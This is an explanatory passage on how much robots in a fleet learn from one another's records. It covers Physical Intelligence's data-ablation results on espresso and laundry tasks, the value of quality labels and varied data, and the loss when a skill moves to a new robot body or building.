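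Ai and colleagues came closer to measuring the benefit. Physical Intelligence keeps records of its robots autonomously attempting tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry. When the researchers left these records out of the training data, the new policy did worse on every task compared, with the largest drop in successes per hour. The robots' earlier work had therefore improved a policy that any compatible robot could run, but the improvement came through retraining, so the robots weren't updating one another as they worked. Some of the records came from specialist policies that were already very good at one task, so part of the benefit was probably ordinary distillation from those specialists.

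More records don't always help. In a separate test, the researchers trained policies on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of their laundry demonstrations. Without labels for speed and quality, adding the poorer demonstrations could make the policy worse. With labels, the policy kept improving as they added data, because it could learn from slow or clumsy attempts without treating them as the right way to do the job. A company that collects records from thousands of robots would therefore need a reliable way to judge them. At Physical Intelligence, people scored the quality of attempts and marked the mistakes.

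Adcock and Musk have announced plans for much larger fleets, but the size of a fleet doesn't show how much its robots learn from one another. A company could measure this by training two policies, one with the records from a group of robots and one without them, then comparing the two on robots outside that group. The espresso and laundry comparison did much of this, but it left out all the robots' own records at once, so it can't show how much any one robot contributed.

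The value of another robot's experience also depends on where that robot works. Removing the most varied fifth of Physical Intelligence's data hurt the policy's performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth. If a company has a thousand identical robots folding shirts in identical laundries, it can copy a policy to all of them, but each robot soon has little new to contribute. Identical robots in a thousand different homes would gather more useful experience, and the company could still give them all the same weights. Google's door with the unfamiliar handle is a small example of how such variety can help.

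Different robots in different places would have the most varied experience to share, but that experience would also be the hardest to reuse. Suppose moving a skill to a new body cuts its success rate by a fifth, and moving it to a new building does the same. If the two effects are independent, a skill that worked 90% of the time on the first robot would work about 58% of the time on the second. The second robot's owner would then have to collect some demonstrations or let it practise, which would probably still be much quicker than teaching it from scratch.
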